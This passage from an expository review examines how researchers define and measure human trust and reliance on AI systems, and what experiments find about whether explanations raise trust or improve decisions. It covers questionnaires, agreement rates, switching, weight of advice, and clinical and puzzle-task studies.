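To test whether trust is warranted, researchers have to measure it before and after they change the model. They can ask people about their trust or watch what people do, and the two methods can give different results. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and measured trust as the percentage of cases in which they followed the model. Trust rose when people saw heat maps. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people different interfaces for a university admissions algorithm and measured trust with a questionnaire. Revealing how the algorithm worked improved people's understanding but not their trust. Scharowski and colleagues point out that although both teams meant to measure trust, Lai and Tan measured a behaviour and Cheng's team measured an attitude.

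Researchers who never define trust still adopt a definition when they choose a measure. They treat trust as a behaviour if they count how often people follow the model, and as an attitude, a belief or an intention if they ask for a rating, depending on the wording.

### The case for keeping attitude and behaviour apart

Scharowski and colleagues follow Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude, so they prefer to measure it with questionnaires. They warn that researchers who confuse trust with reliance may wrongly conclude from questionnaire scores alone that people will use a system, or from behaviour alone that people trust it. They suggest measuring both trust and reliance.

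Attitude and behaviour are related, but neither is a good substitute for the other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

One could object that the argument depends on Lee and See's definition. If trusting a prediction means accepting it, as one passage of the LIME paper has it, counting acceptances is the right way to measure trust. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, also make a practical case for studying behaviour, arguing that a radiographer's diagnosis matters more than what she says about the software that helped her. This justifies measuring reliance, but not calling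 it trust. They quote Lee and See's definition and then measure how far people move towards a machine's advice, but someone might move because she trusts the machine or because she doubts herself.

### Questions and questionnaires

The simplest measure is a single question. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to rate their agreement with "I trust the algorithm" from 1 to 5. This comes closest to measuring an attitude, but each clinician has to decide what "trust" means. With only one answer, a researcher also cannot tell a considered rating from a misreading of the question.

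More specific wording narrows the meaning of "trust". The students in the husky experiment said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, so their answers expressed a belief about its performance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) asks people how willing they would be to rely on a system for later tasks. It calls this "intended reliance", which is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable.

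The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury designed it for automation in general and published it in 2000. Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found an almost perfect negative correlation (about −0.95) between the two groups and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Many later researchers have therefore reversed the five distrust ratings and averaged all 12.

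Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this questionnaire on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing vehicle did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video, giving 2,970 sets of answers.

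A single scale did not fit the answers, scoring 0.887 on an index of fit where 0.95 or more is good. A model that separated trust and distrust scored 0.952 but missed the target on another index. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, so each accounted for about half of the variation in the other. Trust was also more strongly related to positive feelings (a correlation of 0.41) than distrust was (−0.17).

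Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust and never combine them. Suppose a doctor who has never used a classifier answers "not at all" (1 on a 7-point scale) to all 12 statements. Her five distrust ratings become 7s when reversed, so her combined score is (7 × 1 + 5 × 7)/12 = 3.5. Another doctor has seen the classifier do well on adults and badly on children, and averages 5 on trust and 6.6 on distrust. Her combined score is also 3.5, although she has strong views and the first doctor has none.

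The evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes is good but not conclusive. People sometimes misread negative statements, which could make the five distrust ratings resemble each other even if all 12 statements measured the same thing. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but think there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust anyway. In addition, participants only watched videos, and they rated the risk in the good chatbot's video at 8 out of 100, so it is doubtful that they felt the vulnerability that Lee and See's definition requires. Trust scores did differ with the chatbot's quality, averaging 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one.

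Other questionnaires divide trust differently. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) uses an 11-item scale based on Mayer and colleagues' account. The scale has separate scores for "human-like trust", which covers benevolence and integrity, and "functionality trust", which covers competence. One item is the statement that the AI "is likely reliable", which is a belief about the system. Researchers who use different published trust questionnaires can therefore measure different things.

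### Agreement with the system

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's. Researchers who call this trust treat trust as a behaviour. The measure does not account for whether the model was right.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, people accept 67 of its right answers and 8 of its wrong ones, so they agree with it in 75 cases. They also reject 12 wrong answers, which in a yes-or-no task means giving the right answer, so they make 67 + 12 = 79 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Agreement rises to 90 cases, but they reject only 2 wrong answers, so correct decisions fall to 72 + 2 = 74.

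| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 75% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 79 | 74 |
| Right answers accepted | 67 of 80 (84%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The same people's behavior can be accurately reported as increased trust if the researcher measures agreement, or as worse reliance if the researcher counts correct decisions. Without explanations, people accepted right answers about twice as often as wrong ones, but with explanations they accepted both at the same rate and so no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

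*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the agreement rate only sets limits on how many decisions are correct. People who agree with this model in 75 cases could make from 55 to 95 correct decisions, and people who agree in 90 could make from 70 to 90.

Comparing agreement with the model's accuracy helps a little, but two reasonable tests can still give different results for the same behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists several possible signs of excessive reliance. One is that people accept the model's answers more often than the model is right. That is true here with explanations, since people accept 90% of the answers and 80% are right. Another is that people accept wrong answers more often than right ones, which is not true here because the two rates are equal.

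People may also agree with a model because they would have given the same answer anyway. In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They agreed with the model 35% of the time before they saw its predictions and 70% of the time afterwards, so up to half of the later agreement may have occurred without the model.

### Switching to the system's answer

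Researchers can ask people for an answer before showing them the model's, then count how often those who disagreed with the model switch to its answer. This excludes cases where the first answer already matched the model's, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, researchers can't infer reliance from them.

In the 100-case example, suppose people's first answers are right in 60 of the 80 cases where the model is right and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. They initially disagree with the model in 34 cases. If they change an answer only to match the model's, they switch in 9 of those 34 cases without explanations (26%) and in 24 with explanations (71%). The switching rate rises much more than agreement, which goes from 75% to 90%, because agreement also counts the 66 cases where people's first answers already matched the model's.

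Switching is also a behaviour, and it measures the model's influence better than agreement does. But it doesn't show whether people were right to switch. With explanations, 12 of the 24 switches are to right answers and 12 to wrong ones, so people finish with 74 correct decisions, the same number as before they saw the model's answers.

### Weight of advice

If the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the model's answer. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

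$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}} .$$

Suppose a person first estimates 100, the model advises 140, and her final estimate is 130. The result is (130 − 100)/(140 − 100) = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way toward the advice. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means she adopted it completely.

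The weight of advice measures reliance, though some researchers use it to measure trust. *Trust Dynamics in Financial Decision Making* describes it as an indicator of how much people trust and rely on advice. It does not show whether moving toward the advice made the estimate more accurate. In the example, the weight of advice is 0.75 whatever the true value is. If the true value is 120, the person's error fell from 20 to 10. If it is 100, her first estimate was exactly right and the advice introduced an error of 30.

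An average can also hide different strategies. Studies of advice typically find a mean of about 0.3. Love and colleagues explain that this mean could come from people who always move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from people who ignore it 70% of the time and adopt it completely the rest of the time. To distinguish such strategies, they had 89 people make many estimates of the proportions of blue and orange dots on a screen. The most common strategy was to average the first estimate with the advice, but some people gave more or less weight to advice far from their own estimate.

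Researchers also have to decide how to treat undefined and negative values. The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treats these cases as missing. It also changes negative values to 0. A study of dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, keeps negative values as low as −1. If the person in the example had moved away from the advice, to 90, she would score 0 under the first rule and −0.25 under the second.

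### Correct reliance

The dermatologist study also uses two measures of whether people were right to follow the advice. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed them in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those where she was wrong at first and the model was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she stays right, out of those where she was right at first and the model was wrong.

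In the 100-case example, relative AI reliance rises from 7 of 20 (35%) to 12 of 20 (60%) with explanations, while relative self-reliance falls from 12 of 14 (86%) to 2 of 14 (14%). People take good advice more often but resist bad advice much less often. The two measures can also move in opposite directions in real experiments, as they did in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) when explanations included examples.

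A single figure for correct reliance can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. If a model is usually right, people can raise their score just by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a figure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

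None of these measures fits a definition of trust. They are closest to Lee and See's idea that trust should vary with what a system can do, but a doctor who doesn't trust the system at all could get a perfect score by checking all of its outputs.

Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies from 729 search results, and most of the 22 used several measures.

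| Measure | Studies using it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement | 8 |
| Switching | 8 |

The table probably understates how common measures of agreement and switching are in the wider field, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured reliance only in those ways. In 20 of the 22 studies, people gave their own answer before seeing the model's. Measures based on switching require this initial answer, but a doctor at work may see the X-ray and the model's answer together.

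Ten of the studies take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares only the model's answer with the final decision. Ten others use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves out cases where the person and the model were both right or both wrong at first. The remaining two cover every combination and measure whether the model's influence helped or harmed. In the 100-case example, the traditional view covers every case, while Schemmer and colleagues' approach covers 34.

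Even "over-reliance" can refer to different measures. If it means the share of wrong answers that people accept, it rises from 40% to 90% in the example. In Raees and Papangelis's appendix, it is the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. By that formula, it rises from 2 of 34 (6%) to 12 of 34 (35%).

### Reasonable decisions that turn out wrong

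*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that the usual definition of correct reliance depends on how each case turned out. Suppose a doctor has good reason to think a model is 95% likely to be right and she is 60% likely to be. If she follows the model and it is wrong, she counts as over-relying, although she made the sensible choice.

They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. This distinguishes losses caused by following the model too often or too rarely from losses caused by following it in the wrong cases. As a simplification, suppose the ideal decision-maker always knows whether the person or the model is right. In the 100-case example, she would switch to the model's answer in the 20 cases where only the model is right and make 94 correct decisions.

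Without explanations, people switch 9 times. Switching in the best 9 cases would give 83 correct decisions, so they lose 11 by switching too rarely and another 4 by choosing the wrong cases. With explanations, they switch 24 times. Switching in the best 24 cases would give 90 correct decisions, so they lose 4 by switching too often and another 16 by choosing the wrong cases. People given explanations therefore mainly need help telling good advice from bad, but a researcher who saw only that over-reliance had gone up might try to make them more cautious instead.

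Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's data on hotel reviews. The model was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten the average result in every group that saw its predictions. Only for that reason was higher agreement with the model an improvement in that experiment.

### Whether trust should have a score

Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, doubt that any single number for trust is useful. They ask what a score of 5 out of 7 means, and whether the difference between 5 and 6 is the same as between 4 and 5. Two people might give a self-driving car the same score even if a failure would make one of them late and kill the other. If one explanation method gets a higher average score than another, it is also unclear what a designer should do with that result.

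If an experimenter randomly assigns people to two kinds of explanation and their average ratings on the same questionnaire clearly differ, the explanations probably caused the difference. So Benk and colleagues seem to go too far when they say that researchers can't even compare two groups without understanding what the scores mean. But the experimenter can't tell from the scores whether the difference is large enough to matter, or whether higher trust is a good thing.

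Standard questionnaires make such comparisons easier. Researchers often write their own questions and use them in only one study, so nobody can compare the results with those of other studies or knows how well the questions work. But a standard questionnaire helps only if researchers keep its wording, and Vereschak and colleagues estimated that more than half of papers change it. Scharowski and colleagues replaced "system" with "AI" in the questionnaire they tested, so their results apply most directly to that version.

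Using several measures of trust in one study shows how much the result depends on the measure. Nicolson and colleagues used several with their ten clinicians, who first saw only the model's predictions and later saw explanations too.

| Measure | Predictions only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | 2.50 | 3.10 |
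| Agreement with the model | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | 65.8% | 69.2% |

"Appropriate reliance" here means relying on the model when it was more accurate than the clinician and not when it was less accurate. Trust ratings fell while reliance on the model rose, but none of these changes was statistically significant. These are averages, and individual clinicians differed widely. One clinician's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

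Benk and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop measuring trust and instead measure something more clearly defined, such as how useful an explanation is. They admit that nobody has worked out how to do this in practice. This approach would suit a hospital that wants to know whether a classifier improves diagnoses, since correct decisions are easier to interpret than a trust score of 5 out of 7. But if the hospital's doctors refuse to use an accurate classifier, the hospital will need to know what they think of the classifier, which it can't learn by counting their decisions.

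## What experiments find about explanations and trust

A study of ten clinicians is too small to show whether explanations affect trust, so it helps to combine many studies. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for work from 2017 to 2024 and kept 90 of the 1,305 studies they found. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of that size means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

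The studies differed a lot. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation in their results reflects real differences between them and not chance. They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009. If these follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie in the range

$$0.196 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.009} \approx 0.01 \text{ to } 0.38 .$$

So explainability may have almost nothing to do with trust in some settings, and have twice the average correlation with it in others.

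The average also combines different meanings of trust. Sixty of the studies used surveys and questionnaires, and 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, so it is unclear what numbers those 30 contributed. They say they study trust as confidence and predictability, but they also describe it as a decision to rely on something. They do not report separate results for attitudes and behaviour.

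A correlation also doesn't show that explanations raised trust. Some of the studies probably asked people to rate both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it, since Atf and Lewis looked for statistics that describe questionnaires, such as composite reliability. People who already liked the system may have rated it highly on both. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees an explanation.

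### Questionnaires after an explanation

In experiments that measure trust with a questionnaire, explanations often raise it a little. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at visual explanations of a model with and without written commentary from a language model. The commentary raised their trust ratings from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5. Nearly all of this increase went along with people feeling that they understood the model better. Fluent text can make people feel this way even when it is inaccurate, so the added trust may or may not have been warranted.

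*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports higher trust among 34 people when a code-checking tool gave full explanations than when it gave none. The questionnaire included statements that the tool is reliable, that it works very quickly and that the person likes using it. The first two are beliefs and the third is a feeling, but finding the tool more pleasant might be enough to raise a person's score on all three.

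*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested whether clinicians examining images of skin trust a model more when its reasons match their own. The researchers conclude that they do, although the correlation between trust and overlap in reasons was only 0.087 when the clinician and the model gave the same diagnosis. The correlation was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer, and slightly negative (−0.10) when both diagnosed a harmless mole.

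Some studies are hard to classify by measure. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, describes one that found explanations increased trust among intensive care clinicians but did not clearly report how many people took part or how the researchers measured trust.

### Explainability against accuracy

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 short descriptions of clinical AI systems, which varied in eight respects. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on trust, compared with 0.10 for the system's stated accuracy. The clinicians also gave higher ratings when the interface was familiar (0.71) and when their team agreed about the system (0.64).

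Ríos-Díaz calculates that five "process" cues, including these last two and explainability, made up 80.3% of the total effect, and three "outcome" cues, including accuracy, made up the rest. This comparison somewhat favours process, because five of eight equally strong cues would already make up 62.5%. The gap between explainability and accuracy is not affected, because it compares one cue with another.

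The experiment shows what changes clinicians' ratings, but not whether their trust was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues' three-step test needs a model whose quality researchers can change, and this experiment used written scenarios with no model. If an explanation would have raised trust by 0.63 for a bad model as well as a good one, the extra trust would be unwarranted, but the experiment could not test this.

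Whether clinicians who hardly respond to stated accuracy have poorly warranted trust depends partly on how much the accuracy figures varied, since a difference between 90% and 92% should matter less than the difference between no explanation and a full one. Clinicians may also have good reason to doubt a stated figure and to give a colleague's opinion more weight. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained, for example, did much worse at a new hospital than its test result suggested. The largest of the four effects, that of a familiar interface, is harder to defend because familiarity is not evidence that the predictions are right.

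Other surveys seem to contradict this result. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports a survey of American adults in which accuracy outweighed every other attribute of a medical AI system. *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, surveyed 41 health professionals, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust.

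These studies asked different questions. The American survey asked members of the public which AI-assisted visit they would choose, and a doctor's view of a model's reasoning may not matter much to them. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues asked professionals what matters to them, while Ríos-Díaz inferred it from how ratings changed between scenarios. People can sincerely rank validation first and still respond more strongly to an explanation when they see one.

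People's preference for explainable AI also depends on whether they have to give up accuracy for it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* mentions a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them how much accuracy they would sacrifice.

### Telling people about a model's limitations

If explanations can raise trust in bad models, warning people about a model's faults might correct this. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested this idea in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) with 418 members of the British public. Each person judged 15 predictions from a model that looks for melanoma. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation: a melanoma score, a heat map, and a reliability score based on how well the image fitted the training data. One group also learned beforehand that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could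 greatly change the model's output.

People who received this warning rated individual predictions differently from people who received the least information. The two groups also differed on a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, but this difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as a general tendency to trust AI. A study that used only the questionnaire would have reported no effect from the warning.

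Participants also rated each prediction separately for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. The three ratings were strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Participants seem not to have distinguished the concepts, so their "trust" in a prediction may have been little more than a guess at how accurate it was. The study probably encouraged this by paying a bonus to the people who estimated accuracy best.

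Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned beforehand. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often the model was right. On average, the set accounted for 30.6% of the variation in how far case-by-case trust was from the model's measured performance, and the introductory information added only 3.2%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose everyone gives a trust rating of 70 whatever they see, and the model is right in 60% of the cases in one set and 75% in another. People would be 10 points too high on the first set and 5 points too low on the second. The set would then explain all of the variation in miscalibration, although nobody had responded to it. Raw trust ratings avoid this problem. The set of cases accounted for 6.4% of their variation and the introductory information added 5.4%, so both effects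 were modest and about the same size. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

### Written explanations and stated probabilities

A person's decisions are more direct evidence of whether an explanation is useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with university students and paid them for each correct answer.

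The first used visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the model's choice, and once more after seeing an explanation. Seeing the model's choice raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but not their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

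In the second experiment, 100 students formed five groups of 20, one of which had no AI help. Each student in the other four groups saw ten puzzles, of which the model got six right and four wrong. The researchers measured error recovery, the share of the model's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. It was 16.2% (13 of 80) for people who saw a written explanation and 37.5% (30 of 80) for people who saw the probability the model gave to each option.

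This is weaker evidence for probabilities than it appears, because the differences in recovery among the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanation and probability groups also saw answers from different models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a specialized network supplied the probabilities. People with written explanations accepted 84.2% of the right answers, compared with 75.8% for people with probabilities, so their overall accuracy was only slightly lower (57.0% compared with 60.5%).

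Error recovery depends on skill as well as reliance. The puzzles had eight options, so someone who rejected the model's wrong answer still had to find the right one among the other seven. Students working alone got only 24.6% of the puzzles right. Some participants who failed to recover from the model's error may have distrusted its answer but not found the right one.

A system's stated confidence can also cause problems. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian and Asan (2025) showed 28 health professionals a system for diagnosing breast cancer. High confidence scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses. Low scores reduced trust and agreement with the system, and the professionals took longer to decide.

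### An experiment in which explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues' third experiment used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students saw answers from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six of the ten questions. The explanations came from either the model or human experts.

| What people saw with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered | Overall accuracy |
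|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also the only group to do better than the model's own 60%. If the explanations had only made people more willing to agree, they would have accepted more right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones.

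The most likely reason is that people could check these explanations. An LSAT question is a short text, so a reader can compare each step of a written argument with it. Finding a step that doesn't follow gives the reader a reason to doubt the answer and may also point to the right one. Checking a verbal description of a visual pattern takes more work because the reader has to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason but note that the model, the explanations and the probabilities all differed between the two tasks. For instance, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would make its probabilities a poor warning of errors.

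An explanation that argues for an answer can be useful without being faithful. The reader is checking whether the argument supports the answer, and a sound one does even if the model reached the answer some other way. She gains a reason to accept this answer but learns little about how the model will behave on the next question. Feature attributions do need to be faithful, because a list of the words a classifier supposedly used is worthless if the classifier didn't use them.

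People still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. The paper also gives the same test statistic for differences in recovery as for differences in accuracy, probably because of a printing mistake, so the evidence on recovery is less certain than that on accuracy.

People rated their trust in the model's explanations at 4.45 out of 5 and in the probabilities at 4.00. These ratings did not differ significantly across the groups that gave them, although accuracy was 25.5 percentage points higher with the explanations.

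The effect of an explanation may also depend on the reader's expertise. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It describes one study in which explanations made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better, presumably because they could check the explanation against what they knew. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* (2026) whose findings suggest that clinicians might over-rely on the model less if they had to commit to a first diagnosis before seeing its output.

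### Whether to aim for trust or trustworthiness

In response to the mixed evidence on trust, Kästner and colleagues argue that developers should primarily try to make systems trustworthy, even though people may not trust a system that deserves it. Explanations can supply the justification that Kästner and colleagues' definition of trustworthiness requires, so an explanation could succeed even if a questionnaire showed no change in people's trust.

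Atf and Lewis reach a similar view for practical reasons. Designers have much more control over the system than over how people feel about it. If the system is bad, people will either stop trusting it or keep trusting it by mistake, and that mistaken trust may harm them.

A good system has no benefit if people don't use it. Alonso Fernández, Monasterio Astobiza and Ortega Lozano (2025), in *AI-mediated healthcare and trust*, call lack of trust a significant barrier to the adoption of AI in healthcare. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. The physician Yesil (2026) summarizes a study of brain scans in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. Clinicians in that study lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice, and visual annotations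 helped.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in a share $h$ of cases, a classifier is right in a share $a$, and she follows it in a share $u$ of cases without being able to tell which ones it gets right. Her overall accuracy is

$$(1-u)h + ua = h + u(a-h).$$

If a user is right 75% of the time on her own and follows a 90% accurate classifier in 10% of cases, her accuracy is 76.5%. If she follows an 85% accurate classifier in 80% of cases, it is 83%. The less accurate classifier helps her more because she follows it more often. But if the classifier is right only 60% of the time, following it in 80% of cases lowers her accuracy to 63%.

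More use helps only if $a$ is greater than $h$, so developers need to know how good a system is before they try to make people trust it. This supports Kästner and colleagues' view that trustworthiness should come before trust. It doesn't show that developers can ignore trust, and Kästner and colleagues accept that the ideal is to have both.

Afroogh and colleagues suggest that people can rely on a good system without an explanation if qualified experts have tested and certified what it can do. In the American survey that Healthcare Purchasing News describes, approval by the Food and Drug Administration increased public confidence. The Spanish clinicians responded only weakly to stated accuracy, so a certified accuracy figure might persuade them less than it would the public. Letting them check the system on their own patients' records would probably persuade them more.

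### How much the definitions explain

Because papers define trust differently, one can report that explanations increase trust and another that they do not help people decide. Both can be true of the same people. In Cohen and colleagues' study, explanations made students more confident about the visual puzzles but no more accurate. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes three ways such gaps arise. Feedback may leave a person's stated belief about a system unchanged, change it too little, or change it without affecting what the person then does.

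Researchers sometimes use "trust" for something that is neither an attitude nor reliance. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counts a physician as trusting an AI system's answer if she ranks it first of three. She could do that while thinking none of the three was good enough to act on.

Definitions do not explain all the differences between results, though. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery the same way in both of their larger experiments, each of which compared four kinds of AI support. Written explanations from a model had the lowest recovery of the four on visual puzzles and the highest on LSAT questions. The cause must be the task, the model, the explanations or chance. The difference between laypeople and physicians also comes from the users rather than definitions, since both groups had to decide whether to follow wrong advice.

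Even when two studies use different measures, the measures may not explain why their results differ. The experiments by Lai and Tan and by Cheng's team also used different tasks, judging hotel reviews in the first and university admissions in the second. To separate the effect of the measure from that of the task, researchers would have to use both kinds of measure on the same task. A new meta-analysis could also pool questionnaire studies and reliance studies separately and check how much of the 78% remained within each group.
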